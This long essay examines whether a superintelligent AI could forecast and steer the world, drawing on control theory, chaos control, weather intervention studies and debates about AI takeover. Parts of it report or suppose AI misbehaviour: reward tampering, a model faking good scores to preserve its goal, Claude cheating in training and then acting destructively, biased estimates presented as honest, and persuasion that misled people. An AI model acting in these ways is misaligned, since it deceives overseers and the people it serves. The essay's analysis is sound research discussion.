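The premise assumes that the machine prefers some states of the world to others. The usual argument for this starts with agents whose preferences are circular. Someone who prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to London and London to Rome might pay a penny for each swap and return to the starting city three pence poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump.

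Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the full argument. An agent acts as if it is maximising expected utility if its preferences satisfy four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two prospects, it prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting Z instead.
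- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when the chance of Z is small enough, but not when that chance is large enough.

The argument is that an agent that breaks any of these conditions can be led into a series of trades that leaves it certainly worse off. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, the argument goes, so it will avoid such losses and therefore satisfy all four conditions.

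Bales finds that the argument fails for continuity. An agent that breaks this condition may pay a penny to avoid even the tiniest risk of disaster, but that is not a certain loss, and its designers may want it to behave this way.

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) argues against completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and adding or removing a dollar doesn't create one. It might swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, which is worse than what it started with. But it can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, and this policy never requires it to act against its preferences. Bales, however, suspects that the money pump for completeness does work if the question is only how an AI will behave.

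Even a successful coherence argument might reveal little about what an AI would do because, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out, we can infer little about an AI's goals from coherence alone. A pocket calculator acts as if it is maximising the number of correct sums, but it has no plans for the world. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that these arguments still give a reason to expect pressure towards pursuing particular outcomes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that competition may have a similar effect, by selecting agents that behave as if they were maximising something. That is more plausible for trading programs, which survive by making money, than for accounting programs, since few customers would want one that pursued projects of its own.

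Developers can also give an AI rules about its own actions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists things that Claude should never do, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. These rules restrict Claude's actions without giving it goals, so Claude must not help with a biological weapons attack, but the rules do not require it to prevent one. It must not undermine appropriate human oversight even if doing so would stop such an attack. An agent that ranked only outcomes would break the oversight rule in that case. Claude is supposed to make most other decisions by weighing costs and benefits, so the intended result is a mixture of rules and rankings. *Absolutist AI* (2023) argues that money-pump arguments need not erode such rules, because they assume that training rewards only good outcomes, and developers can also reward obedience to the rules.

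### What do current models prefer?

Today's language models give consistent rankings when asked. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI gaining the right to own property. The largest models had circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes, compared with 25% for random choices. When answering open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

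But such a ranking doesn't necessarily motivate a model. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured how seven models ranked outcomes, and used the rankings to predict about 94% of the choices held back for testing. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better work 76.8% of the time. Clearly harmful outcomes did affect the work, which won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated outcome.

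Other experiments have found that models' preferences affect what they do. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned that the answer would decide whether a good or a bad cause received a donation. In one case, the good cause would benefit if the estimate was no higher than 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its figure down to 36 million, while repeatedly describing its estimates as honest. The two studies' results may differ because the estimate decided the donation directly, while an essay first had to win a competition. Betley and colleagues caution that many of the biases they found were small.

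The rankings can also change with the setting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models weighted a partner's payoff and the environment more heavily in questionnaires than in strategic games.

A planner also has to pursue the same ranking over many steps. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models many times on the same tasks and separated consistent errors from those that varied between attempts. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that varied. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, the frontier models they tested date from 2025. Combining several attempts also made the errors more consistent, and a planner with plenty of computing power could easily combine attempts.

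So current models have something like a ranking of outcomes, but it guides their actions only in some settings. A more advanced machine might follow such a ranking much more closely, whether the ranking emerged in training or came from the machine's owners.

### Where would the ranking come from?

The ranking of possible futures could not come from the forecasts. Suppose two machines predict the results of every plan perfectly, but one is built to raise incomes and the other to protect wild animals. They will often choose different futures, and neither will have made a mistake. Decision theory can't be used to determine which choice is right, because it takes the ranking as given. In Dominitz and Manski's words, it "does not question preferences".

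A machine could instead choose the future it predicts people would approve of, but this already ranks futures by approval, and somebody has to decide whose approval counts and when to measure it. Suppose the machine could steer a country towards either cities or villages, and people come to like whatever they grow up with. Fifty years later, people would approve of whichever they got. Predicting this accurately would give the machine no reason to prefer one future to the other.

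## Can an agent steer towards a future it cannot predict in detail?

Once a machine has chosen a future, it has to bring it about. One way is an open-loop plan, a sequence of actions fixed in advance and carried out without further observation. Such a plan is only as good as the forecast behind it. The other way is feedback control, which means measuring the system repeatedly and correcting it each time. People can drive from Lyon to Paris without forecasting every gust of wind or what other drivers will do, because they adjust the steering as they go. A list of wheel turns written before departure would soon be useless. If a machine could steer the world in the way people steer cars, the limits on prediction would matter much less than they seem to.

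Suppose a quantity starts at zero and should stay there, but at every step it doubles and then a disturbance shifts it by up to 0.01 in either direction. If nobody corrects it, the first disturbance has doubled 19 times by step 20, the second 18 times and so on. The quantity can therefore drift as far as

0.01 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^19) ≈ 10,486.

Now suppose a controller measures the quantity after every step and applies a push that cancels what it finds. Only the latest disturbance remains, so the quantity never gets further than 0.01 from zero, however long this goes on. The controller doesn't have to forecast any of the disturbances. It does have to act often, as the table shows. (The push is twice the measured value because the quantity doubles before the push takes effect.)

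| Steps between corrections | Greatest distance from zero | Largest push needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 10.23 | 20.46 |
| 20 | 10,485.75 | 20,971.5 |

A controller that acts every ten steps instead of every five needs pushes 33 times as strong. If the strongest push available is 1, the controller can control the quantity by acting every five steps, but not every ten. Once the quantity passes 1.01, each doubling adds more than the strongest push can remove, so the controller cannot bring it back, however well it chooses its later pushes.

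Measurement errors also make control less precise. If each reading can be wrong by up to 0.05, each push can be wrong by up to 0.1, and the quantity stays within 0.11 of zero instead of 0.01. But each error doubles only once before a new reading replaces it. In an open-loop plan, an error of 0.05 at the start would grow to more than 52,000 in 20 steps.

### How much information does steering take?

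Engineers have worked out the minimum information a controller needs. Suppose a quantity doubles at each step, and the controller receives one bit per step saying whether the quantity is above or below zero. Each bit halves the range in which the quantity could be, and the next doubling restores the range to its old size. One bit per step is therefore just enough to stop the range from growing, and a controller that gets less on average will lose track of the quantity. More generally, the data-rate theorem says that if a quantity grows by a factor of *a* at each step, keeping it under control takes at least log₂ *a* bits per step. When several quantities grow at once, their requirements add up, as *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains in a review of earlier results.

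Disturbances raise the requirement slightly. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proves that a controller receiving one of a fixed set of messages at each step needs at least one more message than the whole-number part of the growth factor a, and that this number is enough. For growth of 50% per step, two messages are enough, and they keep the quantity within 0.04 of zero when disturbances are at most 0.01. With only two messages, this distance increases without limit as growth approaches doubling. Doubling requires three messages, such as "low", "middle" and "high", which keep the quantity within 0.03 of zero under the same disturbances.

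Forecasting the same system takes a similar amount of information to controlling it, but the forecaster needs it all at the start. To predict the doubling quantity 1,000 steps ahead to within 1, even with no disturbances, a forecaster would need a first measurement accurate to about 300 decimal places, which no instrument could provide. A controller also needs about 1,000 bits over 1,000 steps, but it collects them one or two at a time from crude readings, so it can keep steering beyond the forecast horizon.

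The theorem is simplest for linear systems, in which doubling a cause doubles its effect. For nonlinear systems, the same formula gives the rate needed to hold the system near a chosen resting point, but it doesn't cover bringing the system there from an arbitrary starting point.

### How chaos can make steering cheap

In a chaotic system small errors grow quickly, but so do small corrections. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to exploit this. Chaotic motion typically passes close to infinitely many repeating cycles. Each cycle is unstable, so the system soon drifts away from it. Their method holds the system on one of them:

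1. Record the system for a while and find some of the cycles that it briefly follows. This doesn't require knowing the equations.
2. Pick the cycle with the best results.
3. Measure how the system drifts away from this cycle, and how a small change to some adjustable setting moves it.
4. Wait until the system happens to come close to the cycle.
5. Change the setting slightly to bring the system back towards the cycle, and repeat this whenever it drifts.

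Guinn's chaotic rule, which squares the present value and subtracts 1.9, is a good test case. It has a resting point near −0.966, where the value stays the same from one step to the next. A value slightly off this point is nearly twice as far off at the next step. A controller that can change the 1.9 by up to 0.02 can correct an error of up to about 0.01. The uncontrolled value may take a few hundred steps to come that close, but the first correction then reduces the error to about 0.0001 at most, and later corrections can be far smaller. From then on, anybody can predict the value a million steps ahead. Without control, knowing the starting value to within the width of an atom gave a useful forecast for only 49 steps.

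In this example, halving the largest change the controller may make to the setting roughly doubles the time it has to wait. Random noise can also knock the system off the cycle, and then the wait begins again. Ott and colleagues accept that the method fails if this happens often. The controller can also choose only among cycles that the system's own motion already contains, because small nudges can't hold it on any others.

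Even so, *Controlling Chaos* argues that chaos can be "a great advantage". In a system that settles into one steady cycle, a slight change to the settings changes the cycle only slightly, but a chaotic system contains many different cycles. Ott (2006), in a later article with the same title, gives the example of a chemical reactor with chaotic output. Under suitable conditions, its average output is a weighted average of its output on each cycle, so some cycles must do better than the average. Researchers have used the method on lasers, chemical reactions and heart tissue.

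Sensitivity can also help a controller reach a distant target. In 1982, NASA scientists wanted to visit a comet due in 1985. A new launch would have been expensive, but they had an old probe in space with a little fuel left. The combined gravity of the Earth and the Moon makes a probe's motion chaotic, so small burns could greatly change the probe's course, and a final close pass by the Moon sent it towards the comet. This took accurate forecasting as well as chaos, and the motion of spacecraft is much easier to forecast than most things on Earth.

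### Nudging the weather

Steering the weather would be more useful. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, began with a three-variable model by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. The model's path traces a shape like a butterfly, circling in one wing for a while and then switching to the other at times that are hard to predict. Miyoshi and Sun tried to keep it in one wing.

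One run of the model stood in for nature. The controller received only noisy measurements of this run, about nine times per orbit. After each measurement, it updated three simulated copies of the system and ran them forward. If any copy switched wings, the controller used the difference between a copy that switched and one that stayed to calculate a series of small nudges to the run representing nature.

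With forecasts four orbits long, nudges about 3% as large as a typical measurement error kept the system in its wing for more than a hundred orbits. Nudges in random directions didn't work. The method also failed in most cases when the forecasts were shorter than two and a half orbits, which is roughly how long a switch between wings takes to develop. So the controller has to predict the next switch, but it doesn't need to predict where the system will be fifty orbits ahead.

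*Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) then used small nudges to avoid extreme events in a larger model. Miyoshi has since developed a general theory that treats control as the reverse of forecasting. Forecasters keep adjusting a simulation towards the real atmosphere, while a controller would push the atmosphere towards a chosen simulation, such as one in which a typhoon does no damage. RIKEN, the Japanese research institute where Miyoshi works, expects the theory to be useful for systems "from ecosystems to economics" (RIKEN, 2026), but this has not yet been shown.

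The most realistic test so far, *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025), simulated a tropical cyclone on a grid with cells 5 km wide. Every hour for three days, a controller used 100 simulated copies of the storm and a one-hour forecast to decide where to remove water vapour from the air just above the sea. The goal was only to raise the pressure at the storm's centre from about 955 to 960 hectopascals. The storm weakened in five of the six versions of the experiment, all except the one that restricted the interventions most. Interventions worked best about 250 km from the centre, and treating less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time could be enough. An earlier study of cooling the sea to weaken storms had estimated that around 100,000 square kilometres would be needed.

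The nudges were small compared with a cyclone, but they would be a huge task for people to carry out. Removing half a gram of vapour from each kilogram of air, over 1,000 square kilometres and to a height of 500 metres, means extracting about 300,000 tonnes of water. The crew would then have to move to a new place within the hour. The controller also had advantages that a real one would lack, because it received precise readings from every 10 km of the storm and used the same model that generated the storm. Sawada and colleagues say they haven't shown the method to be feasible.

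From the 1960s to the early 1980s, the American Project Stormfury tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding them with silver iodide, without any clear effect. Japan now has a research programme that aims to make heavy rain less intense by 2050, according to *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026), which uses fast AI weather models to search for useful interventions. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) proposes "Weather Jiu-Jitsu", the use of small, well-timed pushes to divert dangerous weather, but acknowledges that its model leaves out the physics of any real push, such as cloud seeding or heating the air with lasers. Better computing would help much more with finding the right push than with delivering it.

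### The argument about pinball

Heninger calculated that an atom-sized error ruins a forecast of a pinball's path after 12 bounces, and concluded that players who can't predict the ball can't plan a strategy that works reliably, so even a superintelligence would soon reach a ceiling. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, replied that the calculation leaves out the player. Experts catch the ball on a flipper, then shoot it up a ramp that scores points and brings it back. Gwern says the best players can keep a ball in play for days and stop only because they get tired. Heninger had described the same style of play and called the result a pretty boring game, but boredom is no obstacle for a machine whose only goal is to score points.

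A player with better equipment could steer the ball even among the discs, where its motion is chaotic. Controlling an error that grows fivefold with each bounce takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information per bounce. Suppose a camera located the ball's path to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce, and a magnet under the table corrected it. The error would be about half a millimetre at the next disc, and the magnet could correct it again. The camera would be a million times less precise than the atomic-scale measurement that failed after 12 bounces, but these repeated corrections could keep the ball on course among the discs indefinitely.

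Gwern argues more generally that speed, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another. The doubling example shows the trade between speed and strength. In fusion reactors, for example, the hot gas is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, so engineers confine it with very fast but fairly simple controllers. Speed can even replace predicting what an opponent will do. A Japanese laboratory built a robot that wins at rock-paper-scissors because it sees the human hand take shape and responds before the person notices. Similarly, a player of matching pennies who could glimpse the other coin in time would not need to predict it.

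A controller can also avoid the unpredictable part of a problem. If individual hurricanes are too hard to forecast or divert, a government could instead change its tax and insurance rules so that fewer people build houses on exposed coasts.

Readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay had a similar argument, in which one held that no agent can control a system beyond its ability to predict it. That is too strong if it means predicting the whole future, but a controller must at least know roughly what each push will do until it can push again. Miyoshi and Sun's controller failed without that knowledge. The data-rate theorem also ties control to prediction, since it shows that a controller needs more information the faster errors grow.

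Control of a chaotic system lasts only as long as the controller keeps intervening. This is difficult when information about the system arrives late. Statistical offices, for example, publish figures for economic output weeks or months after the period they cover, and often revise them later. A rival that measures and acts faster than a superintelligence can also cancel the superintelligence's small nudges, even if the rival is much less intelligent, just as the simple controller in the first example cancels disturbances it could never have predicted.

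### When are short forecasts enough?

Economists have studied how the value of a forecast depends on how far in advance it is made. Millner and Heyen (2017), in *Valuing predictability*, give the example of Anna, who runs a disaster relief organisation on the American east coast. On Sunday she learns that a hurricane will probably reach land on Friday, but not where. She can immediately send supplies towards the most likely place and redirect them as the forecast improves each day. The value of Sunday's forecast to her depends on how much redirecting costs.

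In their model, an agent chooses a position in every period and incurs two losses. One is half the squared distance between its position and that period's ideal, which keeps changing. The other is α times half the squared distance it has just moved. With α = 1, moving one unit adds the same loss as being one unit away from the ideal for one period. The best new position is a weighted average of the old position and the forecast ideals. The table gives the weights for two values of α when the agent counts each period 5% less than the one before.

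| What the new position depends on | α = 1 | α = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The old position | 39% | 72% |
| The ideal for this period | 39% | 9% |
| One period ahead | 14% | 6% |
| Two periods ahead | 5% | 4% |
| Three periods ahead | 2% | 3% |
| Everything later | 1% | 6% |

An agent that can move easily makes little use of forecasts more than a period or two ahead. One that finds moving difficult looks further ahead but mostly stays where it is. Millner and Heyen found that when moving is easy, or the agent is impatient, the most valuable forecast is always the one for the next period. When moving is difficult and the agent is patient, the most valuable forecast is for a later period, though often not much later.

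They also applied the model to forecasts of hurricane tracks, which improved greatly between 1970 and 2015, especially for several days ahead. For agents with α up to 1, much of the gain in value came from the smaller improvements at short range. Improvements in forecasts more than four days ahead contributed less than 15% of the gain, even when moving was very expensive. Planners often want long forecasts anyway. The economist Kenneth Arrow served as a military weather forecaster in the Second World War, and his colleagues found that their forecasts for the following month were no better than chance. When they asked to stop making them, they were told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them for planning.

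The model depends on the agent being able to move again. *How valuable are long-run predictions?* (2021), a summary for the American Economic Association, contrasts such an agent with farmers, who choose a crop at the start of the season and can't change it two months later. They therefore need to know about the whole season when they plant. Irreversible choices are harder still. If scientists release mosquitoes with a gene that spreads through the wild population, the first sign of a mistake may come too late to recall them. A cautious planner can sometimes get feedback in time by trying the release on a remote island first.

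Two of the model's other assumptions matter for a superintelligence. One is that an error of a given size is equally bad in all circumstances, which leaves no place for catastrophes. The other is that the agent doesn't affect the conditions it has to adapt to, but a machine that steered the world would affect them. Because of this assumption, Millner and Heyen think the model suits individuals and firms better than large entities.

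### What does steering achieve?

In the chess example from the start, people could not foresee Stockfish's moves but could be confident that it would win. Yudkowsky had used the same idea years earlier to define a measure of how much an agent steers. *Measuring Optimization Power*, a blog post from 2008, begins with the agent's ranking of outcomes. Count the outcomes that are at least as good, by that ranking, as the one the agent achieved, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. The optimisation power in bits is the number of times one would have to halve the full set to get down to that share:

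optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good).

An agent that achieves a one-in-a-million outcome has exerted about 20 bits of optimization, since 2^20 is about a million. On this view, intelligence consists of predicting the world and steering it, and the bits measure only steering.

It fits the doubling example. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each disturbance is 0.01 up or 0.01 down. After 20 steps without correction, the quantity is equally likely to have any of 2^20 values between about −10,486 and 10,486. With a correction after every step, it always ends at 0.01 or −0.01, the two values closest to zero. Two out of 2^20 values is one in 524,288, which corresponds to 19 bits. The controller made 19 corrections before the last disturbance, and each added one bit.

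The same simple rule would score 999 bits over 1,000 steps, so a high score is not evidence of foresight. The score also depends on how one counts outcomes. If every location counts equally, a stone at the bottom of a valley scores high because few places nearby are as low, even though nobody steered it there. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, includes a default distribution, which describes how likely each outcome would be if the agent did nothing. Measured against that distribution, the stone scores close to zero because it would have rolled down anyway.

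Even a very high score leaves most of the future open. The controller in the example determines only where one quantity ends up. To bring about an exact state of the world, a machine would have to control every detail that tends to drift, with separate measurements and corrections for each. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, and if Albrecht and Phillips are right, quantum uncertainty determines which of them collide. No controller could hold them all in a chosen pattern, but a thermostat can easily keep the room between 19 and 21 degrees. A machine that steered by feedback would likewise have to aim for a coarse-grained state, such as one that keeps the price of wheat or the number of malaria cases within set limits, and accept whatever else happened within those limits.

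## How much power would better foresight give over people?

Many people would oppose the aims of a machine that steered the world, and they could hide information from it, change their plans or switch it off. To achieve its aims, the machine would need an advantage over those people, which is a much lower standard than calculating most possible futures. Similarly, a good club chess player almost always beats a beginner despite being far weaker than the chess program Stockfish.

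### The case for a small advantage

Two computer scientists, Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), argue that even a very intelligent AI would have little advantage in long-term strategy. They expect AI to surpass people at programming, hacking, marketing and at least parts of science. Their argument against a takeover has four steps:

1. To take over the world, an AI would need long-term goals. By their definition, designing a bridge is a short-term task, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Setting a company's strategy for the next decade is a long-term one, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has followed it.
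2. The AI's opponents would have AI too. They could use short-term systems that write code, find security flaws or simulate the effects of a decision. The fair comparison is therefore between a long-term AI and people with these tools.
3. Extra intelligence helps less as plans get longer. The world is chaotic, so beyond some horizon the best forecast comes from a simple rule of thumb, which people can apply as well as any machine.
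4. The AI's greatest strengths would therefore be in short-term work, where its opponents would have machines just as good.

Barak and Edelman compare two imaginary companies, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and one run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human executive could follow the reasoning and check the result. The AI executive would gain an edge only from strategies too complicated to explain, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only once a player has worked through a huge number of possible replies. Barak and Edelman think such strategies are much less useful outside games because events keep disrupting them, and that sensible boards would not follow them blindly.

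The evidence on weather supports the claim about long plans. It is less clear that people with AI tools could keep up. In the 1990s and 2000s, a person and a chess program together regularly beat programs playing alone. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of a similar argument, says this advantage ended around 2013, after which the person had nothing useful to add. The same could happen to executives. If an AI adviser is nearly always right, an executive who overrules it will usually lose money, but if the executive always follows its advice, the AI is in effect making the decisions. Waiting for the executive's approval also slows the company down.

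People might keep one advantage over an AI because other people prefer to deal with humans. Barak expects most people to distrust an AI leader unless it is better than a human one by a huge margin. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that an AI could hide behind a human front, and that plenty of people would volunteer for the job if it brought them money and status.

### What do leaders' test scores show?

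Barak and Edelman support their view with scores from Swedish army entrance tests, which economists matched with men's later occupations. The average score is 5, and the earnings are in thousands of kronor a year.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
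| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Executives and politicians, who make the longest-term plans, earn more than doctors, economists and lawyers but score lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. Companies already pay their chief executives a lot, so they would presumably hire more intelligent ones if that helped.

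Leaders' modest average scores don't show that far greater cognitive ability would bring little power, because every other trait that matters for leadership lowers the average cognitive score of those who reach the top. Suppose success depends equally on sixteen unrelated traits, such as cognitive ability, charm, stamina and luck. The most successful 0.1% of people would then average only 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on each trait, which is almost exactly the average cognitive score of heads of large companies. In the same model, someone ten standard deviations above average in cognitive ability and average in everything else would be more successful than 99% of people. Nobody knows whether the benefit would continue that far beyond the human range, and the Swedish data can't settle it.

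Two other facts weaken the inference. Medical schools select students largely by grades and tests, which boards and voters don't use to choose leaders. In the table, the average score among chief executives also rises with company size, as one would expect if intelligence helped people run larger organisations.

Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, cites a long-running study of gifted Americans in which the benefits of ability continued to the top of the range. About 1% of the general population held a patent. Within the top 1% by ability, 3.8% of the lowest quarter and 7.5% of the highest quarter held one, as did 19% of a group selected at one in 10,000. But patents are granted for technical work, where Barak and Edelman already expect AI to excel. The two sets of data are compatible, and neither measures how well a mind far beyond the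 human range would do at strategy.

### Could developers leave long-term goals out?

Barak and Edelman accept that somebody may build an AI with long-term goals. They think people would lose control only if such AIs were so much more useful than short-term ones that nobody could compete without them. They doubt that long-term AIs would have such an advantage, partly because long tasks are hard to learn from. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, 37% of attempts survive 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 survives 1,000, so an AI rewarded only at the end would hardly ever receive a reward.

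They argue that developers will therefore train AI mostly on short tasks, and that an AI that has learned to maximise its score on each task separately has no reason to give up points now for more later. For example, a programming AI that also wrote the tests for its future work could plant a faulty test, accepting a low score today to get easy points later. Training that rewards each task separately doesn't teach it to do this.

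Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, described two ways in which short-term training could still produce long-term goals. In one, a company rewards its programming AI for how well the business does in the hour after new code goes live, and the AI learns to tamper with that hour's figures. To catch the tampering, the company waits a week before giving the reward, and later a month. Each delay trains the AI to pursue results further ahead.

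The other starts with an AI that happens to pick up a long-term goal during training. If it understands that training changes AIs that score badly, it has a reason to score well so that it keeps its goal. An AI with almost any long-term goal would score well for this reason, so its scores would not reveal a problem. This is plausible but speculative, because it depends on what kinds of goals training tends to produce, which researchers cannot yet predict well.

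There is better evidence that training can have unintended effects. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes an experiment in which the company told its model Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, decided it must be a "bad person", and then behaved destructively in other ways. The training changed Claude's character rather than giving it a long-term goal, but the change extended well beyond the training tasks.

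The argument that long tasks are too hard to learn has also become less convincing, since AI can now do research tasks that take a skilled person several days. Barak and Edelman could still count most of these tasks as short-term, because people can check the work as soon as the AI finishes.

### Do advantages fade or add up?

Kosoy objected to the use of chaos theory itself. Long-range forecasts of a chaotic system reduce to averages only if the system stays within fixed limits, and wealth and technology are still far from any such limits. The world economy has kept growing instead of settling around an average, so a planner can aim to acquire more wealth and technology and build on those gains.

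Barak replied that the future has a predictable part, which a fairly simple trend describes about as well as anything can, and a chaotic part, which is noise in the long run. Complicated rules are especially sensitive to that noise. This is a good answer for forecasting growth that will happen anyway, but it doesn't cover growth that the planner causes. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One grows by 10% a year, and the other makes slightly better decisions and grows by 12%. After 30 years the second is about 70% larger, although neither has had to forecast more than a year ahead.

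Small advantages in repeated contests add up in a similar way. A player who wins 55% of rounds comes out ahead in about 84% of matches of 101 rounds, and in more than 99.9% of matches of 1,001 rounds. In poker, for example, nobody knows the next card, but good players reliably beat poor ones over time. Sotala quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who class warfare with poker as an activity in which the best moves improve the odds but the outcome stays uncertain.

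An AI could therefore outdo people over a decade without a ten-year plan. However, the calculation assumes that no single round decides everything and that the losing side never catches up. If people have short-term AI as good as their opponent's, as Barak and Edelman expect, the 55% may be closer to 50%, leaving little or no advantage to accumulate.

### Are people already near the ceiling?

The advantage in each round depends on how far a machine could outperform the best people. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that machines have little room to do so in some of the areas that worry people most. They attributed machines' superiority at chess to speed. In many other areas, they argued, much of the error comes from chance, which limits how well anyone can do, and "human performance is essentially near that limit". They predicted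 that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

AI has since matched the best human forecasters, which leaves open where the limit lies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that human predictions of protein shapes had also seemed stuck at about 40% accuracy until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. Nobody could have told from the human results how much improvement was possible. The comparison is imperfect because a protein's shape already exists when someone predicts it, whereas the result of an election two years away may not yet be determined by anything a forecaster could discover.

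Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them. The width of the birth canal and the energy brain cells use limit the size of the human brain, and it would be a strange coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful at exactly that size. Experts who imagine how a situation will unfold typically handle about three causes and six steps, and a machine with more working memory could handle far more. Sotala adds that Tetlock's superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than other volunteers were 100 days ahead. This shows how much ordinary forecasters can improve, but not that a machine could outperform the superforecasters by as much.

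Room for improvement is easier to test in persuasion than in general. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion, and suggest trying to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. One reader replied that a person is much better than another dog at getting the bone, because a person can distract the dog or offer it something nicer.

Several experiments published in 2025 found that AI could match or beat people at persuasion:

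- Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate online with a person or with GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, it was the more persuasive in 64% of the comparisons that had a winner. Without those facts it did about as well as people.
- Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct answers in a quiz while a persuader steered them towards right or wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its way more often than human persuaders who were also earning bonuses, and the people it misled earned less.
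- Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 British adults discuss politics with 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in general training added only about 1.6 percentage points. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

The quiz comes closest to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because following the bad advice cost people money. The sums were small, though, and giving a wrong quiz answer is very different from handing over a password or starting a war. The British results suggest that AI can become somewhat more persuasive than ordinary models, but that making a model more capable produces only part of that gain.

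Amodei worries that a personal AI could get to know someone over years and use that knowledge to shape their opinions, which these short experiments didn't test. He sees early signs of this in people who have fallen in love with chatbots or lost touch with reality while using them. These cases show that some people are vulnerable, but not that an AI could persuade most people of whatever it argued for.

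Weak persuasion can also change an outcome if it reaches enough people. If 30 million people vote and the winner's margin is 300,000, the result reverses when just over 150,000 of the winner's voters switch to the runner-up. An AI that succeeded in one conversation in a hundred would need about 15 million conversations to do this. That would take a huge number of canvassers, but a popular chatbot could easily manage it. A rival chatbot could win back some of the same voters.

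### Strong limits and a possible takeover

Amodei's two essays show that someone can reject the premise and still fear a takeover. The earlier one, *Machines of Loving Grace*, describes millions of copies of a hypothetical AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as people. It lists five limits on what they could achieve. Some processes in the outside world, such as cell growth, take time however intelligent the AI is. Data may be lacking, as in particle physics. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even an extremely powerful AI could predict them "only marginally further ahead" than people and computers can today. Human laws, habits and concern for others rule out many shortcuts, and some shortcuts are physically impossible.

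Most of these limits loosen with time. An AI short of data can help build a better particle accelerator, and one held up by slow animal experiments may find a way to replace them with experiments in a dish. *Machines of Loving Grace* still predicts diminishing returns to intelligence. In an interview quoted in *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, Amodei doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on LessWrong, a commenter asks how anyone can be confident that an AI would find no way around the bottlenecks. The answer surely depends on the bottleneck, since an AI may find a quicker experiment but not a way to send signals faster than light.

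Concern for laws and people restrains only an AI that has it. A hostile AI could break the law whenever it expected to get away with it.

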